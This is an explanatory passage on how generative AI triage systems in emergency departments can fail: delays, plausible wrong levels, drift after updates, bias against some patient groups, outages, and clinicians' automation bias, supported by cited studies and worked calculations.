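An accuracy score counts all wrong triage levels alike, whether or not a nurse could notice them. A generative triage system can fail in six ways. It can give no answer or a late one, produce obvious nonsense, or suggest a wrong level that sounds plausible. It can also give a sound answer to the wrong input. Its suggestions can shift gradually after someone changes the model, the prompt or the screen, and its errors can fall mainly on certain groups of patients. A nurse will usually notice a missing or nonsensical answer while the patient is still at triage. The other failures can continue for weeks while the screen looks normal.

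### Failures a nurse can see

The least harmful failure is a blank screen. If the nurse asks for a suggestion about the 58-year-old woman with jaw discomfort and nothing appears, the nurse works through the decision points using the written scale. If the nurse can do that well, the failure delays the woman's triage by perhaps half a minute.

A slow system is worse, because no error message appears and each delay is short enough to tolerate, so the nurse has no clear point at which to give up on it. A nurse who needs five minutes per patient can triage twelve an hour. If each suggestion takes two minutes longer and the nurse waits for it, that falls to between eight and nine. With twelve people arriving every hour, about ten are waiting without any triage after three hours, and one of them could be having a heart attack.

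A nurse will easily recognise nonsense. The system might propose a nonexistent triage level 7, break off mid-sentence, or describe a different patient. In the Thessaloniki study, unusable answers made up as much as a tenth of one model's output. The nurse can discard such an answer and carry on, but the same fault may have altered other patients' answers while leaving them plausible, so it is worth reporting even when it did no harm.

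### Failures that look like normal work

A plausible but wrong suggestion, such as "probable dental pain" for a heart attack, looks like any other. ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to advise people at home, made errors of this kind in a much-discussed test. The abstract reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* says that researchers ran 60 clinician-written cases under 16 sets of conditions, producing 960 answers. The tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

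According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*, the tool did well with clear emergencies such as stroke, but in more complex cases it often reassured users even when it had identified dangerous symptoms. A triage nurse who skims the explanation and finds the right warning sign may assume that the system has taken it into account.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) dispute the 52% figure in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They object that the test resembled an exam, forcing the tool to pick one of four lettered options and preventing it from asking questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot. This is a fair objection to the rate, but it has less force for a hospital system, which must choose one of five levels however the conversation went. A hospital system also gets vital signs and works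 beside a nurse, though, so nobody should expect the same 52% there.

Staff usually discover a plausible but wrong triage level from the patient's later care or condition, not from the system. A doctor sees the woman an hour later and orders an ECG, or a colleague finds her grey and sweating in the waiting room. They may not connect the delay with the system's suggestion. If the system instead rates a patient as too urgent, the patient gets a bed early and goes home with painkillers, and probably nobody counts it as an error.

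Sometimes the model correctly assesses the wrong patient's information, and this mistake is hardest to catch when the two patients resemble each other. Suppose the record of the previous patient, a 61-year-old woman with a tooth abscess, is still open. "Dental infection, level 4" may be right for her, and it would not look odd to a nurse seeing a 58-year-old with a sore jaw. If the previous patient had been a boy with a broken wrist, the nurse would have noticed the mix-up at once.

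A missing fact can do the same damage. The woman's heart rate of 96 is less reassuring if she takes a beta blocker, and a system without her medicine list cannot allow for that. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, found that language models performed better than conventional machine learning when records were incomplete or came from a different hospital. On data from a second Korean hospital, the best language-model method reached a kappa of 0.667, compared with 0.369 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. This helps accuracy but makes missing information harder to notice, because a language model can write a fluent suggestion without a blood pressure reading, whereas a cruder program might stop and report that the reading is missing.

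The system can also create faulty input itself if one step summarizes the record and the next proposes a triage level from that summary. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) checked GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Invented content appeared in 42% of them, and 47% left out something clinically relevant, mostly from the physical examination or the history of the complaint. Most of the errors were minor, with an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But omissions are hard to spot in any summary, because the reader has to check the full record to find them. Text in the record can also mislead a model, whether or not anyone intended it to.

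A gradual change may begin with an improvement, such as a newer version of the model, a prompt rewritten by a hospital analyst, or a redesigned form that moves the medicine list to a second page that fewer nurses fill in. In the children's hospital study described earlier, adding a summarising step to a small model improved overall agreement but more than tripled under-triage. Most triage studies test one version of a model at one time, so a department can learn little from them about what the next update will do.

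Such a change is hard for a triage nurse to notice. Suppose a department has 150 patients a day, 30 of whom belong in level 2. The system proposes too low a priority for 15% of those 30, and after an update the share rises to 20%. One or two more patients a day would then be given too low a priority. A nurse who triages six level 2 patients in a shift would meet one extra error about every third shift, and would have to recognise it as an error each time.

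Someone who checks the results can find the change, but it takes a while. If the old error rate $p_0$ is known to be 0.15 and the new rate $p_1$ is 0.20, the number of level 2 patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 \approx 430$$

At 30 a day, that takes just over two weeks, and in that time about 20 more patients get too low a suggestion than would have before the update. The calculation also assumes that an expert works out the correct level for all 430, which would take a lot of time.

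### Errors that fall on some patients

The woman's record might mention that she has come to the department many times this year, or that she once had a psychiatric emergency. Neither fact makes a heart attack less dangerous, but such details can change a model's output. A system that does well on average may still do badly for patients whose records contain them.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a test of this by Philip Jarrett and colleagues. Using emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts, they paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. They then asked three open-source language models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should come first. Given neutral clinical information, all three models picked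 the higher-risk patient at rates well above chance. The researchers then added other details to see how the choices changed.

The science journalist Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that the team ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and this label did harm in every model and dataset. Mentioning a psychiatric history had the same effect in up to 9.5% of comparisons. Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

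The great strength of this design is that it uses what happened to the patients. Many bias tests show only that an answer changed, while this one shows that it changed for the worse. The figures are the highest in any model and dataset, however, and they describe choices between two people, so they do not mean that 9% of frequent visitors would get the wrong triage level. The wording result is also less clean than it sounds. One pair of phrases in the university's account contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These describe patients in different medical situations, so the effect mixes tone with content. (If anything, recent injection is a reason for more concern.)

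The lack of a consistent effect of race is only partly reassuring, because other details can stand in for race. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) studied 32 such details, including housing, insurance and how the patient arrived. ChatGPT drafted a favourable and an unfavourable sentence for each detail, and Zhang revised them. Zhang then added each sentence in turn to 220 emergency records and asked GPT-4o mini for an ESI level. For three-quarters of the details, the two versions led to significantly different average levels. Some details moved the level in the same direction whether the sentence was favourable or not.

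Arrival by ambulance can act as a proxy for race. The model associated it with greater severity, and in the hospital's data, White patients came by ambulance more often than Black patients at the same triage level. A model that gives weight to ambulance arrival could therefore favour White patients as a group even if it did not use race.

Zhang's study is a preprint by a single author at a high school, and it tests one small and rather old model. Several of its sentences also contain medical information. For example, the ambulance sentence adds that the patient had trouble getting transport, and a nurse might reasonably worry about a delayed arrival. The three-quarters figure therefore probably overstates the bias, though the reasoning about ambulances doesn't depend on it.

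A patient's race or sex alone has affected some models' output. Lee and colleagues tested eleven combinations of model and prompt on a set of emergency records, changing only those two facts. Race made a statistically significant difference in seven of the eleven and sex in four, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed neither effect. All of these models are now out of date, but the differences between them are a good reason for a hospital to test the model it plans to use.

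*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding one detail to a patient's case changed the triage level a model assigned. The researchers used 352 visits to a children's hospital and told the models to ignore social details unless they changed the clinical urgency. They dropped one of the ten open models because its answers varied too much from run to run. Among the other nine, the added detail changed the level in 5% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. The steadiest was a small model the researchers had trained on triage cases, and the least steady was MedGemma-27B-IT, a larger model made for medicine. Most of MedGemma's changes were towards a less urgent level.

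A model that never changed a patient's level in response to new information would pass a test for bias but be useless at triage, so Aljohani and colleagues checked the steadiest model by adding findings that should change the level. The model moved every patient to a more urgent level when the added text described an active seizure, and 93% of patients when it described severe breathing difficulty.

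In this audit, GPT-OSS-120B changed its triage level in 41% of cases, but about half of the changes were upwards and half downwards, so its average level moved by less than a hundredth of a level. A monthly report of average urgency would not have shown these changes. The steadiest model gave a less urgent level in 10.5% of cases when the text mentioned a busy night or weekend, compared with 6.5% for a weekday daytime arrival. Neither a nurse nor software should give a patient a less urgent level because the department is full.

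Not every change of level in these figures is a bias, because some added details, such as a warning call from the ambulance crew, can be good reasons to change it. The paper's tables are hard to reconcile for one model. It changed its level in over 70% of cases when only race or language was added, a higher rate than its overall result seems to allow.

A nurse cannot run this test at the desk, because she sees each patient only once and with one record. Counting cases is also slow. If the rise from 15% to 20% in the earlier example affected only a group that makes up one patient in twenty, the department would need more than nine months to see 430 level 2 patients from that group. Altering single details in old records can reveal the problem before the system advises on any patient.

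### Who notices, and how soon

The table applies this to the same department of 150 patients a day. The times are rough estimates, except for the two periods calculated above.

| Malfunction | Who notices | How soon | Patients affected meanwhile | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer, or a late one | The triage nurse | Seconds if the screen is blank, perhaps half an hour if it is slow | Everyone in the queue, through delay | Unaided triage, and a fixed limit on how long to wait |
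| Visible nonsense | The triage nurse | Seconds | Usually one | Discarding the answer, triaging unaided and reporting the fault |
| Plausible wrong level | A nurse who already suspects something else; otherwise a doctor, or nobody | Minutes to hours; perhaps never for over-triage | One at a time, with an unknown total | The nurse's own judgement, and another look at waiting patients |
| Sound answer to wrong input | A nurse who compares the details on the screen with the patient | At once or not at all | One for a mix-up, everyone if a data link fails | Showing which patient and which readings the system used |
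| Gradual change | Someone who compares results over time | Two weeks or more | About 20 additional under-triage suggestions in the example | The same test cases before and after every change |
| Errors in some groups | Someone who compares groups or alters test records | Nine months or more by counting, or before the system goes live | Potentially every member of the group | Paired records that differ in one detail |

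Nurses can take over only when someone knows that the system has failed. For the last four malfunctions in the table, a department may have excellent nurses ready and never call on them, so it first needs a way to detect the failure. The nurse with the patient has to catch a single wrong triage level or a mixed-up record. Catching a gradual change or a group error requires someone who can compare many cases and has the authority to act on them, so it depends on how the department arranges its monitoring.

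### What hospital outages have shown

Hospitals have far more experience of losing computers than of losing AI. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, based on internet scans that were already running to detect cyberattacks. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 had a direct role in patient care, including staff access to records, imaging and fetal monitoring.

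Links to patient records at 52 hospital organisations were down for a median of 5.1 hours. Most services came back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days because someone had to repair each affected computer by hand. External scans can show that a system stopped responding but not what staff did about it, and some hospitals may have had a workaround.

Outages caused by ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a hospital's computers and demand payment, tend to last much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint on the CrowdStrike failure, puts the average at more than 24 days for attacks that force a hospital onto its downtime procedures. A department can get through five hours by calling in its best triage nurse, but over 24 days every nurse on every shift, including the newest, has to be able to triage unaided.

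The best measurements in emergency departments come from hospitals near those hit by cyberattacks. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted a group of four hospitals in San Diego for four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two nearby emergency departments whose own computers worked throughout.

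| Measure at the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Patients who left after triage without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area, minutes | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Median stay of admitted patients, minutes | 614 | 822 | 680 |

Visits were still well above their old level after the attack, so part of the rise probably had another cause. The jump in patients who gave up waiting is harder to attribute to something else. These patients had been through triage, and their safety depended on whether the nurse had identified those who should not leave. Stroke care held up much better, with the median time to a brain scan staying at 18 or 19 minutes even though stroke alerts rose from 59 to 103. As with the ECG protocol in California, a fixed routine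 for one dangerous condition seems to have kept working under strain.

Abouk and Powell (2024) studied attacks across California between 2014 and 2020 in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*. Emergency visits rose by up to 7% at nearby hospitals and fell at the hospital under attack, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds*. San Diego may therefore have been an unusually bad case, though the effect was in the same direction.

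The evidence on whether ransomware attacks increase deaths is mixed. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked attacks to the claims of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38% among patients who were already there when an attack began, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found no significant difference in emergency department deaths in England during the 2017 attack. WannaCry lasted less than a day, which may explain why the results differ. The American figure covers inpatients, so it doesn't measure the effect of triage failures.

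None of these studies measured the effect of losing access to a language model. A hospital that rents a commercial model also depends on its supplier, where an outage can affect every customer at once. A service that is available 99.5% of the time is still down for about 44 hours a year, and some of those hours may well fall on a busy evening.

### When one event takes out everything

In a common-cause failure, a single event disables several things that people had relied on separately. As an invented example, suppose the AI is unavailable 1% of the time and the patient record 0.5% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down together for 0.005% of the time, or 26 minutes a year. If half of the record outages also take out the AI, because both use the same network, both are down for 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year. The shared network accounts for all of this fifty-fold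 difference.

Phones can fail too. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries. Hospitals lost patient records, internal telephones, pagers, internet access, patient monitors, imaging and laboratory systems, though not all in every attack. The patients most at risk included those with stroke, cardiac arrest or major trauma, who need urgent treatment and whom triage is meant to identify. If the nurse is supposed to phone a senior colleague when the AI stops, the phones may be down for the same reason. Networked printers also went down during the CrowdStrike failure, so a department that plans to print paper forms only when it needs them might be unable to.

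A surge of patients can make this worse. When one hospital is attacked, ambulances can go to neighbouring hospitals, which take the surge while their own systems still work. But a faulty update or an outage at a shared supplier can affect many hospitals in a region at once. With no neighbour running normally, a department may have to triage more patients than usual with neither record nor AI. The San Diego figures do not cover a surge and an outage in the same department.

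### Losing the record and losing the advice

When the staff in San Diego lost access to patient records, they went back to paper, and many hospitals keep forms and written downtime procedures for that purpose. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often underprepared for these procedures and that medical errors become more likely during their use. But the task is well understood, because the nurse still decides the triage level in the usual way but records it on paper.

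Losing the AI's advice is a different problem from losing records, and few departments have probably rehearsed it, since few have used a generative system for long. A paper form lets the nurse record a triage level but doesn't help with choosing between 2 and 3. A nurse who has spent a year confirming suggestions may find that choice harder than filling in the form. If a hospital's drills for losing its records only check that the paperwork gets done, passing them doesn't show that its nurses can triage without the AI.

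The AI and the record can also fail separately. If the AI stops while the record still works, the nurse can look up the woman's beta blocker and decide unaided. If the record goes down while the AI keeps running on a supplier's computers, the nurse may type in the complaint and vital signs and get a confidently worded suggestion that doesn't account for the beta blocker. Everyone in the department knows that the record is down, but the suggestion looks the same as usual.

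## How often do clinicians follow a wrong suggestion?

A suggestion that ignores the beta blocker does no harm if the nurse notices the omission and chooses the right level anyway. This human check is the usual reassurance about such systems, and researchers in several specialties have tested it by giving clinicians wrong advice and counting how often they followed it. Clinicians often did, though the rate varied a great deal with the task, the person and how the advice appeared on the screen.

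Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Accepting wrong advice is an error of commission. For example, the nurse reads "probable dental pain, level 3" and enters level 3, although the woman with the jaw discomfort has just said it began on the stairs. Missing something because the machine did not flag it is an error of omission, as when the system lists no cardiac warning signs and the nurse never asks about exertion.

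### Wrong advice on scans and wounds

The best-known experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the product did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results by experience:

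| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. As Sánchez points out, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those from systems that clinics use, and no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misjudged alone. The drop in accuracy therefore combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice.

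*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment that avoids that problem, because its nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

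With 30 readings per group, it could be luck that the very experienced readers seemed unaffected by wrong suggestions. The task may also explain it. An expert can check a marked aneurysm by looking at that spot, and can see if it is just a harmless bulge. A triage level is more like a BI-RADS category, which is an overall judgement that can't be checked by looking at one spot.

Errors of omission are harder to study because researchers have to measure what people failed to look for. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers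 spent less time looking at these cases when they used the AI. They searched less carefully because no prompt appeared, rather than weighing the AI's opinion and deferring to it. The study was small and its cases contained an unusually high number of AI errors, but a similar problem could arise with any triage system if staff come to rely on it to alert them.

Clinicians followed wrong suggestions from computers long before generative AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of automated ECG readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

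In the experiment closest to nursing, Kücking and colleagues asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture). Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, reports that correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 10. That would raise the accuracy of someone who is right half the time to about 91%. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a tenfold rise in probability, which would be impossible for anyone who was already right more than a tenth of the time. According to Liu and colleagues, wrong advice made people significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. Longer work experience gave some protection here too.

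### Wrong advice from language models

The reasons a language model gives may help a clinician spot its mistakes or may make them more convincing. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, designed a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising language models. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians were given the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

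The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average reasoning scores of 84.9% for physicians given sound recommendations and 73.3% for those given flawed ones, an adjusted gap of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages seem to include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If so, and if both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

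Because the trial had no group without AI and no group without training, it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, or how much the training helped. It does show that 20 hours of training doesn't eliminate the problem.

Warnings may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), also a preprint, describes a similar trial with 72 trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, in which three of the six recommendations were again flawed. One group also saw the model's benchmark score and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

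The researchers planted the errors in one model's text, where other models could easily flag them. But models often make the same mistakes as each other, as Srirag and colleagues found, so in triage a traffic light built this way could well be green for a heart attack that every model misclassifies as toothache.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared ways of presenting a model's reasons. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with images. A control group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats, including any mistakes. "Followed" in the table means that the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's, or its first choice if it gave a list. Most entries are ranges because the rate depended on whether the explanation was correct.

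| What the radiologists saw | Model's accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the control group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps doctors recognise errors, but their data support this only weakly. Radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning as when they saw almost no explanation. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, and this format's advantage disappeared in an analysis limited to cases where the model's output was equally good or bad in all three formats.

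The result for lists is more striking. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, so the doctor stops thinking of others. If a triage system explains a level 3 with "dental abscess, jaw joint disorder or sinusitis", the nurse may find it harder to consider a heart problem than if the screen had given no causes. But the model's wrong answers came from seven cases in the list format and only four or five in the other formats. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so the difference in cases might explain part of the result.

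### Would they have made the same mistake alone?

A clinician who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have been misled by it, or may have made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separated these two possibilities. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 voice consultations with simulated patients. The AI system listened to every conversation and generated diagnoses, but the doctors could see them in only 140 of the 260 consultations.

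When the system was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for about 17 percentage points, and that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions came from cases that misled both the doctors and the software.

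This makes the harm from automation bias look smaller than in the mammography experiment, but it also makes a human check less reliable, because a doctor who would have made the same mistake alone can't catch it in the software. The woman with the jaw discomfort is such a case, since the absence of chest pain can mislead a nurse and a language model in the same way.

Overall, the doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the system and 62.3% without it, after adjustment. The cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors who worked alone could not look anything up, and one of the paper's three authors works for the company that makes the system.

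### What triage nurses would do

No published experiment appears to have given triage nurses deliberately wrong triage levels from a generative system and counted how many they accepted. The literature on nurses consists mostly of surveys, interviews and agreement rates. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports 76% to 92% agreement between AI triage suggestions and expert nurses, and mentions a Jordanian pilot in which nurses worried about automation bias. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments about their intention to use an AI triage system, which they had all used for at least three months. The TriageGO study doesn't show how often nurses follow wrong suggestions either, because it never recorded what they would have decided alone.

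Triage nurses may follow wrong advice more often than the doctors in these experiments, partly because they have less time. According to Mao and colleagues, triage nurses in China have three to five minutes to gather the information and choose a level. Qazi's physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and Spitzer's radiologists had no time limit. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, which compared people with software on wound images, deliberately left out time pressure. Liu and colleagues note that people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to check. Checking is harder when patients are queuing. In the Madrid simulation, the system's benefit seemed to shrink after a busy two hours, although this too could be chance.

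Fluent wording is a second reason, but there is less evidence for it. Sánchez considers it plausible that confident prose makes a wrong answer more persuasive, but says none of the studies in his review tested this directly. The radiologists in Spitzer's study did not follow wrong diagnoses noticeably more often when they came with a page of reasoning. In another experiment Sánchez cites, physicians given the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Perhaps people who are unsure take advice regardless of its source.

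Unlike a radiologist reading a written case, however, a triage nurse can see the patient. Sweat on the woman's forehead might lead the nurse to reject a wrong suggestion, no matter how much text supports it. Only an experiment with realistic patients would show how often that happens.

### Rejecting good advice

A nurse who distrusts the system can also harm patients. Suppose the nurse has decided that the woman has a dental problem, the system proposes level 2 because of her age and nausea, and the nurse dismisses this as another false alarm. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls the rejection of useful machine advice "algorithmic aversion".

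In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have gained so little from the model because they dismissed its correct suggestions or because they asked it poor questions, but the trial did not measure which. In another trial, on treatment decisions, doctors improved with a model, but according to *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* they did no better than the model alone.

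Correct suggestions usually outnumber wrong ones, so rejecting a small share of the correct ones can cause more errors than accepting a large share of the wrong ones. In the Madrid simulation, the system's leading suggestion was correct and visible in 89 consultations, and the doctors put a different diagnosis first in 16 of them, or 18%. If a system were right for 900 of 1,000 patients and a clinician behaved as those doctors did, the clinician would make 162 errors by rejecting 18% of the correct suggestions and 57 by accepting 57% of the 100 wrong ones.

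Those rates come from hard diagnostic cases and a weaker system, so the totals do not predict what would happen in triage. They do show why telling nurses to be more sceptical is a poor remedy on its own. Nurses who trust the system less accept fewer good suggestions as well as fewer bad ones. To protect patients, they need to be able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

### A formula for joint error

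Tajima offers a simple way to put both mistakes into one calculation:

$$\text{error} = R(1-A) + (1-R)(1-p)$$

Here *R* is the chance that the nurse follows the system, *A* is the share of its suggestions that are right, and *p* is the nurse's accuracy when she relies on her own judgement. Suppose the system is right for 90% of patients, the nurse alone is right for 80%, and she follows the system for 70%. Out of 1,000 patients, 700 get the system's triage level, and 70 of those levels are wrong. The other 300 get the nurse's own level, and 60 of those are wrong. That makes 130 errors, a rate of 0.13, compared with 200 (0.20) if the nurse worked alone.

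The formula can also be written as (1 − *p*) − *R*(*A* − *p*), which shows that the system helps only if it is more accurate than the nurse. If it were right 70% of the time, the same nurse would make 270 errors with it and 200 without it. The 90% figure is generous, since the best system on real records, the one in Hong Kong, matched the experts' triage level exactly for 80.2% of patients.

The second version also implies that whenever the system is more accurate than the nurse, the error rate is lowest if the nurse follows every suggestion. In the example, that gives 100 errors instead of 130. This strange result follows from assuming that the nurse is as likely to follow a wrong suggestion as a right one, which means the nurse isn't checking the suggestions at all.

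To drop this assumption, let $R_r$ be the chance of following a right suggestion and $R_w$ the chance of following a wrong one:

$$\text{error} = A(1-R_r)(1-p) + (1-A)\left[R_w + (1-R_w)(1-p)\right]$$

All three nurses below follow the system for 70% of patients overall, with the same *A* and *p* as before.

| Follows right suggestions | Follows wrong suggestions | Errors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
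| 70% | 70% | 130 |
| 75% | 25% | 85 |
| 67% | 100% | 160 |

The nurse who can tell good suggestions from bad makes fewer errors than the system alone. The last nurse still makes fewer than the 200 errors made without the system, but accepts all of the system's mistakes. A department that knew only that its nurses followed 70% of suggestions would not know which of these kinds of nurse it employed. Tajima examines a variant in which clinicians catch wrong suggestions more often than the basic formula allows, but it does not cover clinicians who catch them less often.

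The benefit shrinks further if the nurse and the system tend to misjudge the same patients. Suppose the nurse in the middle row, working alone, is still right for 80% of all patients but for only 40% of those the system gets wrong. The errors then rise from 85 to 105, and the combination is slightly worse than the system alone. The Madrid doctors made the same mistakes as the system without seeing its suggestions, which suggests that this is a realistic worry.

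Like kappa, the formula counts under-triage and over-triage alike. Suppose the nurse's 200 unaided errors were 20 under-triages and 180 over-triages, and the 130 errors with the system were 40 under-triages and 90 over-triages. Total errors would fall by about a third, but under-triage would double. If one under-triage is as bad as ten over-triages, the weighted harm would rise from 380 to 490. A department should therefore run the calculation separately for each type of error.

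The weakest part of Tajima's work is the data on how often people follow a system. It comes from three experiments in which 3,502 people recruited online, with no medical training, guessed whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. The researchers measured how often people agreed with a system's yes-or-no prediction, but even someone who ignored the system would agree with it fairly often. In one experiment, people agreed with the system 64.2% of the time when it was right for half the cases and 66.4% when it was right for 80%. The data don't show whether nurses are equally insensitive to accuracy, but if they are, a department could not count on them to rely less on a system that got worse.

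Tajima uses these figures to estimate that novices on complex tasks need a system that is right at least 89% of the time to keep errors below 10%. The estimate assumes that clinicians working alone are never wrong, which is unrealistic for novices. It also relies on assumed effects of experience and complexity. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative, and a hospital should not use them as a purchasing standard.

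### What a human check can catch

Nurses are likely to catch a suggestion that conflicts with what they already know or can see, such as a level 4 for a patient who is struggling to breathe. They are much less likely to catch a mistake if noticing it requires a fact that nobody has asked about, or if they would not have thought of the correct answer anyway. So it matters whether nurses form an opinion before seeing the suggestion, although those who have already decided may also be slower to accept good advice.

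Even when nurses reject most wrong suggestions, errors still get through regularly. In the example of a department with 150 patients a day, the system proposes too low a level for 15% of the 30 daily level 2 patients, or 135 patients a month. If nurses accepted 30% of these suggestions, as Spitzer's radiologists did when shown a single diagnosis with its reasoning, about 40 patients a month would get too low a level. The number would be nearly 80 if nurses accepted 57%, the rate in the Madrid simulation. Some of these patients would have been under-triaged without the software too.

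Daily use did not reveal the poor overall performance of the Epic Sepsis Model, a predictive tool that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone outside its developer evaluated it. According to Sánchez, an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays then found that the tool had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

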